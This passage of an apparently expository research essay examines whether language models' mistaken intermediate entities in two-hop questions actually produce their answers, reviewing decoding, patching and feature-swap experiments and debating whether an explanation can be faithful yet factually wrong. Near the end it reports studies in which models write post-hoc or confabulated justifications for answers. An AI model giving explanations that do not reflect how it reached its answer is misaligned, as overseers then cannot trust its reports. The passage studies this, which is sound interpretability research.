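It isn't possible to tell how much of the change came from the decoder, because the models' accuracy changed too. Gemma 2 2B answered 24.7% of questions correctly in 2025 and 7.1% in 2026, so the two versions classify quite different sets of correct answers. Bhan and colleagues cautioned in 2025 that they might have decoded too few hidden states to capture the model's reasoning, but both versions use seven layers at the last subject token.

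The result seems fairly stable when a different language model picks out the bridge named in each explanation. When Bhan and colleagues replaced Qwen3-32B with Phi-4 for this step, the share of Gemma 2 9B's right answers in which the decoder found the stated bridge rose only from about 61% to 62%. The choice of questions matters far more. For Gemma 2 27B, the decoder found the stated bridge in 69% of right answers on Wikidata but 27.3% on Socrates. However, the model got only 3.4% of the Socrates questions right, and the reported percentages are all close to multiples of 1/11, so the Socrates figure may rest on as few as 11 answers.

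### The decoder's own associations

Even if none of the matches are due to chance, the name may not have been in the hidden state. If the state holds little more than the game's title, the decoder could still output "Square Enix" by looking up a company associated with that title during the second run.

This explanation could apply to the Chomsky example. The decoder reads the last token of "Carol Chomsky", which contains the surname or at least the end of it. Noam Chomsky is by far the most famous person with that surname, so the decoder could name him even if the model had not identified Carol Chomsky's husband. Decoding the correct bridge there is therefore weaker evidence that the model resolved it than it first appears.

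Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the insertion can add information, so a successful reading doesn't prove that the hidden state stored all the decoded information. They reply that the second run has no access to the first prompt except through the inserted state, and they claim only that the information can be decoded from that state with the help of the later layers.

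That claim is careful, but the layers that follow can do a lot of computation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the same kind of insertion to help a model combine facts, and its accuracy on a set of two-step factual questions rose from 20% to 50%. A second run can therefore complete a step that the first run missed. The settings for Gemma make this easier, because a state taken from layer 9 and inserted at layer 3 passes through six layers a second time. Back-patching, which Biran and colleagues used to repair wrong answers, works the same way.

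Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether decoders reveal anything that a person couldn't get from the text of the prompt alone. They tested two decoding methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), on Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, using six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or the company behind a product. LIT trains the decoder to answer questions about hidden states and gives it the states of all the prompt's tokens at one layer.

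As a comparison, Li and colleagues gave the same model just the text of the prompt and the question, with no hidden states.

| Share of facts correct | Llama 3.1 8B, all six kinds | Llama 3.1 8B, product's company | Ministral 8B, all six kinds | Ministral 8B, product's company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38% | 32% | 27% | 47% |
| LIT | 64% | 67% | 61% | 67% |
| Text only | 64% | 67% | 68% | 68% |

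Patchscopes did worse than plain text despite having many more attempts. Following earlier studies, Li and colleagues inserted each hidden state at every layer of the decoder in turn and accepted the answer if it appeared in any of the outputs.

They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from a single hidden state. A model that saw only this imperfect reconstruction named the right company for 39% of products, compared with 32% for Patchscopes. Hidden states evidently keep enough of the original text for a decoder to answer some questions from general knowledge. For athletes' sports, though, answers based on the reconstruction were correct 49% of the time, compared with 73% for Patchscopes, so a recovered prompt doesn't explain everything Patchscopes finds.

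If a model has learned who made a product, it can give the right answer from the text alone, but its hidden states may also contain that fact. The test can't distinguish these two sources, so the results don't show that decoders only repeat their own knowledge. In Llama, LIT also beat the text-only comparison on two kinds of fact, athletes' positions (66% to 59%) and sports (84% to 76%), which may mean that it sometimes extracts extra information from the hidden states. Li and colleagues conclude that such tests are a poor way to judge decoders.

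Bhan and colleagues partly answer the objection by using one model for both runs. If the decoder associates a game with Square Enix, so does the model under study, and the decoder's output reveals something about that model. But it reveals an association the model has in general, while the claim about an alternative pathway is about what the model did when answering one question.

The explanation has the same weakness, since the model writes it in another run. A single false association between the game and Square Enix could put the company's name in both the explanation and the decoder's output, even if the original run went straight from the game to "Japan". The control with other questions' bridges can't rule this out, because the model doesn't associate those companies with this game.

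Changing the question would be more informative. In "The country of the company that developed [game] is", the words about the company come before the title, so they can affect the hidden state at the title's last token. A researcher could replace them with "the composer of the music for" and decode the same token again. If "Square Enix" appeared just as often, the decoder's output would probably reflect a general association with the game. If it appeared much less often, the hidden state would contain something specific to the question about the company. Yang and colleagues found such an effect when they replaced "singer" with "plagiarist". They converted hidden states directly into word probabilities, which leaves less room for a decoder to add its own knowledge.

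### Where bridges appear in the layers

If a model works through a bridge, the bridge should become readable before the answer does. *Layer-Order Inversion* tests this with Patchscopes on Llama 3 8B and the 2021 model GPT-J 6B. The questions have two to four hops and come from MQuAKE, which records the intermediate facts. The main results cover questions that the model answered correctly when it was also correct on each separate hop.

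The table gives the average first layer at which the decoder found the first bridge at the subject's last token, and the same average for the final answer at the prompt's last token.

| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, first bridge | 4.6 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, final answer | 10.1 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J 6B, first bridge | 4.4 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-J 6B, final answer | 8.4 | 5.1 | 9.5 |

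For two-hop questions, the bridge on average becomes readable before the answer, as expected, but for four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer becomes readable before the first bridge. This is the inversion that the paper's title refers to. The researchers take it as evidence against a strict hop-by-hop process. They propose that the lower layers recall many related entities at once, some more likely than others, and that attention in the higher layers then selects what is needed for the answer.

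Individual two-hop questions vary a lot around the averages. In the 258 two-hop questions where the decoder found both the bridge and the answer in Llama 3, the answer was decodable before the bridge in 37%. The share was 46% for three hops and 70% for four. So even when the model gets a simple question right and the bridge is correct, the answer is often decodable before the bridge that supposedly leads to it.

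Some of this may be noise. Final answers are often common entities that random text mentions, and a chance early match would make an answer seem to appear sooner than it did. When the researchers kept only the 10% of readings most similar to the questions across the whole dataset, the four-hop gap in Llama 3 shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. GPT-J doesn't show the four-hop inversion relative to the first bridge, though it answered only 42 of those questions correctly. Some of the inversions counted in individual two-hop questions could also come from chance matches.

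The results at the last subject token, where Bhan and colleagues look for bridges, depend less on exact timing. The decoder frequently found all the entities in the chain there, including later bridges and the final answer, although the first bridge was often the most common. The token seems to hold, or at least to prompt, a group of related names. For a Japanese console game, these could include Square Enix, Nintendo and Japan, even if the model had not identified Square Enix as the maker. Even a name that the model clearly represents may play no part in producing its answer.

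### Newer decoders

Some newer decoders recover correct facts more often. LIT reaches 64% in Llama, well above Patchscopes' 38% but only equal to the result from plain text. LIT's accuracy also depends heavily on the model it reads. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's hidden states, accuracy for a product's company was 5%, compared with 67% when Llama read its own.

In their filler-token experiments, Brauer and colleagues used a method that needs no training to recover intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases, with a language model as judge. They then removed the true values from the judge's list of candidates and confirmed that the judge wasn't simply guessing them from the task.

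These scores measure how often a decoder gives the true fact. A decoder could score well by using its own knowledge of the world, but that knowledge would be a handicap when the bridge is wrong. If the model under study represents Square Enix as the maker of a Nintendo game, a good decoder has to report "Square Enix" even when its own knowledge points to Nintendo. Li and colleagues tested decoders on models whose knowledge differed from the decoders' own. When a decoder had knowledge that the model under study lacked, it tended to fabricate an answer from that knowledge.

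## Whether the wrong bridge produces the answer

Even if the hidden state contained "Square Enix", the model may have answered "Japan" without using it. Saying that the model used Square Enix is a causal claim. It implies that if a researcher replaced the bridge w, here Square Enix, with another company v at that point in the same run, the answer would change from r2(w) to r2(v).

A decoder can't test whether the wrong bridge produces the answer, because it reads a hidden state without changing the original run. Bhan and colleagues treat a decoded bridge as a strong indication that the bridge matters for the answer, but they never change a bridge in their two-hop experiments. They do change concepts in another part of their study, where the models sort news articles and legal clauses into categories. They subtract a concept, such as "athletic competitions", from the hidden states a tenth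 at a time and measure how the probability of the chosen category changes.

### Four ways to reach "Japan"

At least four causal structures could produce the right answer, the wrong explanation and a decoder output of "Square Enix":

- The answer runs through the wrong bridge. The model identifies the maker as Square Enix, retrieves the country of Square Enix and prints "Japan".
- A shortcut gives the answer. The model associates the game directly with Japan, and Square Enix is just something else it associates with the game.
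- The correct bridge gives the answer. The model gets to Japan through Nintendo, which the decoder misses, and Square Enix does nothing.
- Several routes agree. Square Enix, Nintendo and a direct association may each make "Japan" more likely.

Three tests could help tell these apart. A researcher could replace Square Enix in the hidden states with a French company such as Ubisoft, erase Square Enix without replacing it, or leave the hidden states alone and ask for the company's headquarters city, which is Tokyo for Square Enix and Kyoto for Nintendo.

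| Route to "Japan" | Replace with a French company | Erase Square Enix | Ask for the headquarters city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through Square Enix | "France" | "Japan" becomes less likely | Tokyo |
| Shortcut from the game | "Japan" | "Japan" | No clear prediction |
| Through Nintendo | "Japan" | "Japan" | Kyoto |
| Several routes | "France" or "Japan", depending on their strength | Probably "Japan", with less confidence | Tokyo or Kyoto |

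Only the headquarters question distinguishes the effect of Square Enix itself from that of the attribute it shares with Nintendo. Even if the hidden state contains little more than "Japanese game company", replacing it with "French game company" would change the answer to "France". Erasing the state would lower the chance of "Japan" whether it represents Square Enix or only the shared attribute. But "Japanese game company" isn't enough to choose between Tokyo and Kyoto.

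"Tokyo" is still weaker evidence than it looks, because it's a good guess for any Japanese company. A better test combines two of the others by asking for the headquarters city and replacing Square Enix with Capcom, which is in Osaka. Both companies are Japanese, so a change from "Tokyo" to "Osaka" would have to come from the identity of the company.

When several routes support the same answer, looking only at the model's top answer can be misleading. Suppose that Square Enix raises the model's score for "Japan" relative to "France" by 3 logits, and a shortcut raises it by 2. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and the example assumes that these are the only two possible answers. Together, the 5 logits give "Japan" a probability of 99%. If a researcher erases Square Enix, the shortcut's 2 logits remain and "Japan" is still the top answer at 88%, so Square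 Enix seems to have had no effect even though it supplied most of the support. If the researcher instead replaces Square Enix with a French company whose effect is equally strong, "France" gets 3 logits to Japan's 2 and becomes the top answer, with a probability of 73%.

### Information that is present but unused

A model can fail to use the right information even when its hidden state contains it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that assign a different word to each of two keys, with filler text after each assignment, and then ask for the first key's word. On trials where Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, gave the wrong word from the set of possible answers, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct word from the final layer's hidden state.

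With 256 tokens of filler, the probe was right 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. The probe could therefore recover the correct word from the same vector that the model converted into a wrong answer. At 1,024 tokens, the model got none of 400 trials right, but it got 399 right when the researchers restated the assignment every 128 tokens.

These are copying tasks, so they don't measure how often a model fails to use a bridge entity. A trained probe can also pick up patterns that the model's output layer doesn't use. But the tasks still show that decoding a fact, even from the top layer, isn't evidence that the fact determined the output.

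Karim and colleagues also propose a measure of how much of the available information a model uses:

η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

V is the correct value, H is the hidden state, Y is the model's choice, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. This works when each value leads to a different output. It would fail on the Square Enix question, because "Japan" reveals little about which company the model represented, even if the answer depended entirely on that company.

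*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* has an example closer to two-hop questions. The researchers trained an eight-layer model from scratch on invented facts and found that by layer 5 it represented the bridge entity at the token for the first relation. They then replaced this representation with one of the same entity taken from a different fact. Late in training, the model usually still answered correctly, so the two representations were largely interchangeable. Replacing the original representation with random noise lowered performance, which showed that the model depended on it.

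Accuracy nevertheless stayed near chance when the second fact had appeared in training only on its own, never in a two-hop question, even though the model had learned both facts and formed the correct bridge. The researchers argue that when the model learns a single fact, the lower layers already produce the answer, so the upper layers learn only to convert that answer into output, not to apply another relation to a bridge entity.

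A bridge can therefore appear in the usual place and form but contribute nothing to the answer. The model studied was tiny and trained on symbols, so the explanation may not carry over to Gemma or Mistral. But it concretely explains how a model could represent Square Enix clearly and still reach "Japan" some other way.

### Excluding shortcuts

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) sorted two-hop questions into two groups in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*. They are a different team from the one that ran the "Superstition" experiments. Like Biran and colleagues, they looked for shortcuts by removing part of each question. If the model could still answer with the subject or one of the relations hidden, they classed the question as a factual shortcut. To count as latent reasoning, a question had to pass this shortcut filter and have a single answer, and the model had to name the correct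 bridge when it wrote out its reasoning.

Across eight models, they classified 35% to 47% of the questions as shortcuts and only 6% to 10% as latent reasoning. For LLaMA 2 7B, 1,878 of the 4,728 questions were shortcuts and 328 were latent reasoning. About half of the questions fell into neither group, so the low rate of latent reasoning reflects strict criteria at least as much as an absence of reasoning.

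The Square Enix case couldn't be included in the latent-reasoning group, because to qualify, the model would have to name Nintendo in its written reasoning. The criteria that keep the group clean also exclude cases with wrong bridges.

The shortened questions have a weakness too, because they don't rule out a bridge. If a model answers "Japan" to "The country of [game] is", it doesn't need the words about the company, but it might still get to Japan by identifying the company.

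Yang, Sun and colleagues then converted the hidden state at the subject's last token into vocabulary probabilities, took the 1,000 most likely tokens, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the bridge. In LLaMA 2 7B, 58% of the tokens did so for latent-reasoning questions, but only 5% for shortcuts. The share related to the final answer was similar in the two groups, at 38% and 35%. The log of the ratio between the bridge's share and the answer's share classified around 90% of the questions correctly.

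That measure still relies on what the model encodes, and Yang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that encoding a bridge doesn't prove the bridge is decisive. So they lowered the scores of bridge-related tokens, slightly raised those of subject-related tokens, and converted the result back into a hidden state. The probability of the final answer fell, and it fell more in LLaMA 2 7B than in the 13B model. They conclude that information about the bridge plays a decisive role.

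The conclusion may be too strong, because the edit doesn't completely separate the bridge from the answer. The edit lowers every token related to the bridge unless the token is also related to the subject, according to the published formula. If the bridge is France and the answer is Paris, the edit could lower the answer directly, because passages about France often mention Paris. For Square Enix, it might lower "Japan", and the researcher again couldn't distinguish the company from its country.

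Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions from their Socrates dataset when the subject and answer might have appeared together in training. If that removed the shortcuts, most right answers should depend on some bridge.

However, Bhan and colleagues' decoder found the reference bridge in only 36.4% of Gemma 2 27B's right answers on Socrates, compared with 64.9% on the Wikidata questions. The lower figure may be only 4 answers out of 11, so it is weak evidence. Either some shortcuts remained or the decoder missed bridges the model was using. If the decoder often misses bridges, its failure to find Nintendo is poor evidence that the model didn't use Nintendo as a bridge.

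The same doubt applies to the category that Bhan and colleagues call "shortcut learning". It contains right answers where the explanation doesn't give the correct bridge and the decoder finds neither the stated bridge nor the reference bridge. This category makes up 13% to 28% of right answers, depending on the model. Some may be real shortcuts, but an answer would also fall into this category if the model used one of these bridges and the decoder missed it.

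### Experiments that change the bridge

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) performed one of the clearest bridge swaps in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024, as it completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", where the bridge is Texas.

They first built a replacement model, which approximates the original but has units that are easier to interpret. These units, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts such as Texas or the idea of saying a capital. By tracing how the features influenced each other, the researchers found a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" together to Austin. They then tested this path in the original model:

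- When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed. The model named other state capitals.
- When they suppressed the features for "capital", the "say a capital" features weakened but the Texas features hardly changed.
- When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

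The swap is the most informative of these because it tests for a particular new answer. General damage to the model might stop it from outputting "Austin", but would be unlikely to make it output the capital of California.

Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence of a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so even in this tidy example several routes lead to the same answer. The answer "Sacramento" shows that the altered bridge could override whatever the shortcut contributed, but not how much the Texas step contributed to the original "Austin", because the researchers chose the strength of the inserted features. They also report that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes.

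*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gives evidence from Gemma 2 27B, one of the models that Bhan and colleagues tested. Each question was a list of examples, such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," from which the model had to infer that it should name the capital of the last city's country. The answer here is Ottawa because Oshawa is in Canada, but the prompt never mentions Canada or the word "capital".

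Attention heads are the separate units within each attention layer that move information between tokens. The researchers took the output of a few heads from one prompt and inserted it into another. The first prompt might pair universities with their countries' telephone codes, and the second might pair cities with their countries' capitals. If the heads carried only the final answer, the model's answer to the second prompt should shift toward a telephone code. If they carried the university's country, it should shift toward that country's capital, which wasn't the answer to either prompt.

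The model often gave the capital. Patching just two heads in layer 24 this way moved the predicted capital into the model's ten most likely answers at least 73% of the time and made it the top answer more than 40% of the time. Before the patch, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. Gemma 2 2B had only a weaker and noisier version of this mechanism.

The researchers also measured how far the patch moved the model from one answer to the other:

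(Δ before − Δ after) / Δ before

Here Δ is the average logit of the original answer minus that of the predicted new one. The measure is 0 if the swap has no effect, 1 if the two answers end up level, and above 1 if the new answer overtakes the original. In the earlier example, with 3 units from Square Enix and 2 from a shortcut, swapping in the French company changes Δ from 5 to −1, so the measure is 1.2. If Square Enix had supplied 2 units and the shortcut 3, the measure would be 0.8. The model would still answer "Japan", but the measure would reflect the contribution from Square Enix.

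This design would suit the Square Enix case. A researcher could take the heads' output from the original question about the game's country and insert it into a question about the headquarters of an American game's maker. If the output encodes Square Enix, the answer should move toward Tokyo. To check that "Tokyo" isn't just a guess for any Japanese company, the researcher could repeat this with a game that the model correctly attributes to Nintendo, and the answer should then be Kyoto. Unlike asking the model for the headquarters directly, this tests information from the run that produced "Japan".

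Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, looked for heads that carry a bridge entity to the final answer in two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They wrote two-hop questions in five languages and, for each language, kept only those where the model could state both facts but answered shortened versions of the question incorrectly. Llama answered only 35% of the 10,059 remaining English questions correctly.

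They scored each head by its importance when the model had to work out the bridge, minus its importance when the prompt supplied the bridge. They then tested each head separately, which left 70 of the 5,120 heads in Llama and 42 of the 5,120 in Qwen that served all five languages. They disabled these heads by replacing each one's output with its average over many questions.

| | Before | Selected heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
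|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Korean questions | 49% | 6% | 46% |
| Qwen, Spanish questions | 35% | 15% | 35% |

The percentages are typical probabilities of the correct answer, converted from the average log probabilities that Kim and colleagues report. Log probability dropped most for Llama on Korean questions and least for Qwen on Spanish questions. The researchers also doubled these heads' output on questions that a model got right in English but wrong in another language. This corrected 37% to 52% of Llama's errors and 12% to 35% of Qwen's, depending on the language. Doubling the output of random heads corrected an average of 10% of Llama's errors and 5% of Qwen's.

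This is strong evidence that the heads matter for two-hop questions, but weaker evidence about what information they carry. Replacing a head's output with an average removes everything specific to the question, not just the bridge. Kim and colleagues used Patchscopes to check for the bridge only in a separate set of language-specific heads, which had smaller effects, and not in the shared heads in the table.

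### From correct bridges to wrong ones

These experiments mostly start from bridges that the model got right, because researchers want to know how successful reasoning works. They also choose swaps that should change the answer. For a question about a company's country, replacing Nintendo with Square Enix would be uninformative, because the answer is "Japan" for both.

The Dallas experiment did, in one sense, test a wrong bridge. Dallas is not in California, but when the researchers inserted California as the state, the model gave California's capital. The second hop therefore doesn't seem to require a bridge that fits the subject. If Square Enix became the bridge early and strongly enough, a model could plausibly retrieve Japan from it.

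But researchers can make an inserted bridge as strong as they like and suppress its competitor, whereas a mistaken bridge that the model forms by itself may be weak, appear late or share the hidden state with the correct one. None of the swaps above shows how often such a bridge determines the answer.

Bhan and colleagues come closer to testing the models' own mistakes, though by changing the prompt. They took questions that the models had answered wrongly and added the correct first fact, for example that Ingmar Bergman directed *Persona*. If wrong bridges had caused the wrong answers, this hint should help more when the model had a wrong bridge than when it already had the correct one. The difference should be larger when the decoder had found the stated bridge in the hidden states.

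The researchers' score for this prediction, which is positive when the prediction holds, was 0.48 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.14 for 9B and 0.22 for 27B. This is consistent with at least some decoded wrong bridges contributing to wrong answers. On a smaller set of 352 questions that the researchers used to compare methods, the scores were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.75, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The test also doesn't directly show whether wrong bridges produce right answers, which may instead come from a shortcut or a second bridge.

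### Changing the second relation

When a model answers correctly, Bhan and colleagues change the second relation, as in the earlier example of asking for the father of *Persona*'s director instead of his home country. A model that used the correct bridge the first time can use it again, while one that used a wrong bridge or a shortcut is more likely to fail.

The test divides right answers into four groups, according to whether the stated bridge was correct and whether the decoder found it. If A is the accuracy of a group on the changed question, the score is

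log [ (A(correct, decoded) / A(wrong, decoded)) / (A(correct, not decoded) / A(wrong, not decoded)) ]

The first ratio compares correct bridges with wrong ones when the decoder found the stated bridge, and the second makes the same comparison when it didn't. A positive score means having the correct bridge made more difference in the decoded cases, as it should if decoding picks out bridges the model uses.

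| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, all questions | −0.04 | 1.18 | 0.40 |
| Ratio of the two ratios | 0.96 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Score, 352 questions | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

The second row assumes natural logarithms. Under that assumption, the advantage of correct bridges in Gemma 2 9B was 3.3 times as large when the decoder had found the stated bridge as when it had not. The 2B model showed practically no difference, even though it had the largest share of alternative pathways.

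The 9B result shrinks to 0.17 on the smaller set of questions, and the scores have no error margins. The sample contains 1,500 right answers per model, so each model has only about 100 to 120 alternative pathways. If the smaller set has a similar mix, it contains at most about 30 of these pathways per model, so a few answers could change the score considerably.

A positive score also needn't come from the alternative pathways. In the following invented example, both rows give the same score:

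| Correct, decoded | Wrong, decoded | Correct, not decoded | Wrong, not decoded | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 0.51 |
| 40% | 40% | 18% | 30% | 0.51 |

In the first row, the model does much worse on the changed question when the decoder had found a wrong bridge than when it had found a correct one. In the second row, the model does equally well either way, and the score comes entirely from the cases where the decoder had found nothing. Bhan and colleagues report the final scores but not the four accuracies, so readers can't tell which pattern produced them.

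The larger problem is that the test measures only lost accuracy, not which wrong answer the model gives. Suppose the changed question asks for the headquarters city and Nintendo is the correct maker. If the model had mistaken the maker for Square Enix, it should answer "Tokyo" rather than "Osaka", but the test counts both as wrong. A model might also fail because it had used a shortcut to Japan and never identified a company, or because it doesn't know where Nintendo has its headquarters.

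The opposite error is also possible. If the new relation is the currency of the company's home country, Square Enix and Nintendo both lead to the yen. The model would lose no accuracy even if it used the wrong company both times.

A more direct test would count how often the new answer is the one that the wrong bridge predicts. Researchers would first ask the model where Square Enix has its headquarters, since the prediction depends on the model's answer to that question. They would then compare the rate of matches with the rate for other companies the model might have named. If the model answers "Tokyo" far more often after naming Square Enix than after naming a company in another city, its answers depend on something specific to the company. The test would need no access to hidden states, so researchers could also run it on closed models.

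### When an intervention misleads

Intervening on the hidden states would still be the best way to learn what happened in the original run, but the result can be wrong in both directions. If a researcher erases Square Enix and the answer stays "Japan", the model may not have used Square Enix, or another part of the model may have taken over. Kim and colleagues warn that setting a head's output to zero can activate such backup routes, and that zero is far from the values the head normally produces, so they used averages instead. An average is closer to normal but doesn't prevent other heads from compensating.

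If the answer does change, the intervention may have damaged something other than the bridge. Lindsey and colleagues suppress features by forcing them to a negative multiple of their original values, which can put the model in a state it wouldn't reach on ordinary text. They also had to insert features more strongly than usual for some swaps in the Dallas prompt, all of them swaps where the new bridge wasn't a US state. Inserting the features for a French company at several times their natural strength might make the model answer "France" even if its original answer didn't depend on Square Enix.

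A researcher can reduce this risk by inserting the replacement at the strength it has in ordinary questions about that company's games. Swapping Square Enix for another Japanese company while still asking for the country would also help. If "Japan" becomes much less likely after that swap, the procedure itself is disturbing the model.

The effect of a swap also depends on the token and layer where it is made. The decoder reads the last token of the game's title, but the model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt. If attention has already copied Square Enix to that later token, replacing it at the title is too late to affect the answer. Swapping it at the title in progressively lower layers, and separately at the last token of the prompt, would show whether a bridge that seemed to have no effect had already been copied.

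## Whether an explanation can be faithful and wrong

Suppose an intervention showed that the model did reach "Japan" through Square Enix. Its explanation would then be wrong about which company made the game but right about how the model reached its answer. Whether it counts as a good explanation depends on which of these we are judging.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two standards that researchers often mix up. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Correctness is a third standard, which here means whether the named company made the game. The Square Enix explanation is plausible because Square Enix is a famous Japanese game company, and it is incorrect if the dataset is right. Neither fact shows whether the explanation is faithful.

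Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness shouldn't use right answers provided by humans. Researchers need to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and a test built on right answers tends to test for what people think the model should have done. By this rule, the dataset's listing of Nintendo isn't evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

They also warn against judging faithfulness by whether an explanation helps people. In their invented example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, even though the highlights never reflect its reasoning. The worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful, such as one given to a judge who relies on a model to predict reoffending.

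### The argument and its premises

The case for calling the Square Enix explanation faithful is short:

1. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer.
2. The process that produced "Japan" ran through Square Enix.
3. The explanation reports that it ran through Square Enix.
4. So the explanation is faithful, even though Square Enix didn't make the game.

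The conclusion follows from the premises, but each of them is open to objection.

The best objection to the definition comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's own survey of the field. They found that many tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. One model might get to Japan through Square Enix and another through Nintendo. Because they give the same answer, a method that named a different company for each would seem to be unfaithful.

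But the assumption covers all of a model's predictions, not just one. When asked for the company's headquarters, the first model should answer "Tokyo" and the second "Kyoto", so they don't make the same predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg present the assumption as one that other researchers rely on, and leave its merits for later discussion.

The claim about the process is much weaker, because nobody has shown that the model used Square Enix as an intermediate step in reaching this answer. The Dallas experiment suggests that a wrong bridge entity could produce a right answer, so an explanation could be both faithful and wrong, but the experiment doesn't show that this explanation is.

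The model may also have used a vaguer intermediate step, such as "a Japanese game company". The explanation would then be right about the general route but wrong about the detail. Jacovi and Goldberg think strictly faithful explanations will probably never be found, because every explanation leaves something out. They recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, which would give this explanation partial credit.

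One objection to the last premise is that the explanation is about the game, not the model's processing. Bhan and colleagues prompt the model with "Give me a simple explanation of your answer." If the model replies that Square Enix made the game and is Japanese, it has made two claims about the games industry, one of them false.

The usual reply is that the request is about the model's own answer, so readers reasonably take the response as an account of how the model reached it. Every test of faithfulness depends on that reading. But a reader who trusts that account may also come to believe that Square Enix made the game. "The model took Square Enix to be the maker" would avoid this problem, since it could be true whoever made the game.

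Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) hold in *FaithCoT-Bench* that written reasoning with incorrect steps can still be faithful if it accurately shows the model's process. Of the 1,183 pieces of reasoning that two experts labelled, 189 were faithful but led to a wrong final answer, and 185 were unfaithful but led to a right one.

In these counts, "wrong" describes the final answer, so they don't measure how often cases like Square Enix occur. The labels also came from people reading the text. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against this, arguing that anyone who could see whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning wouldn't need the explanation. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the process is unobservable and that they rely on visible signs, such as skipped steps. Experts can agree on how to apply the distinction, but their labels don't confirm what happened inside the models.

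Shen and colleagues also count reasoning as unfaithful if the model constructed it to justify an answer it had already reached. This is a serious problem for the Square Enix explanation, because the model wrote it after printing "Japan".

### The common-cause problem

When the model explains its answer, its input starts with the same question. Later tokens can't affect the hidden states of earlier ones, so if the text through the game's title is identical, the title gets the same hidden states as when the model answered. If those states encode Square Enix, the explanation can draw on them whether or not the answer did.

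The false association between the game and Square Enix may therefore have caused both the decoder's output and the explanation, even if "Japan" came from a shortcut.

Agreement between the explanation and the decoder is evidence for the pathway only if it is more common when the pathway is real. Suppose, for illustration, that they agree in 90% of cases where the answer went through the stated bridge and in 60% of cases where a common cause was responsible instead. If the two possibilities started out equally likely, agreement would raise the chance of a real pathway from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

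A researcher could test separately whether the answer and the explanation depend on the company represented in the hidden state at the title. Replacing Square Enix with a French company only while the model answers would test the answer, and replacing it with Capcom only while the model explains would test the explanation. The second replacement should be Japanese because the model has already printed "Japan" and might not name a company from another country.

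| What draws on Square Enix | French company inserted while answering | Capcom inserted while explaining |
|---|---|---|
| The answer and the explanation | "France" | Capcom |
| Only the explanation | "Japan" | Capcom |
| Only the answer | "France" | Square Enix or another company |
| Neither | "Japan" | Square Enix or another company |

The decoding test has the same result in the first two rows, but only the first row shows an explanation that is both faithful and wrong. In the third row, the answer depends on Square Enix, but the explanation names it for some other reason, such as its fame, so the explanation is accurate by luck. It satisfies Jacovi and Goldberg's definition for this answer, but the same model's other explanations would be unreliable.

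The model may also have worked backwards from "Japan" to a company that would justify that answer, and an experiment on committed answers suggests that models do something similar.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested two Gemma 2 models and three Qwen 2.5 models on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Here, unlike in Bhan and colleagues' set-up, the models wrote their reasoning before the final answer. Cox and colleagues took the hidden state just before the reasoning began and computed

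w = average state before a "yes" − average state before a "no"

They used this direction to predict the final answers on new questions. For Gemma 2 9B, the predictions scored 0.96 for sport and 0.88 for logical deduction, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. So the answer was often largely predictable before the model had written any reasoning.

They then added multiples of w to the hidden states while the models wrote, which pushed the models from a right answer to a wrong one. In one case, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made a sentence about him seem plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases, the models gave true premises and then a conclusion that didn't follow. Stronger steering made incoherent reasoning more common.

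Random damage seems unlikely to explain the confabulations, because the invented facts fit the new answers. Steering along w also flipped more answers than steering equally hard in unrelated directions, although those had a noticeable effect too.

It is less clear that the models were inventing reasons for an answer they had already chosen. Steering may have changed what they represented about Messi, not just their answer. If so, "Messi is a basketball player" would accurately reflect the altered representation, and the reasoning would be faithful but wrong. The cases with true premises show that steering can change an answer without changing the facts the models state, but those cases don't settle what happened when the stated facts changed too.

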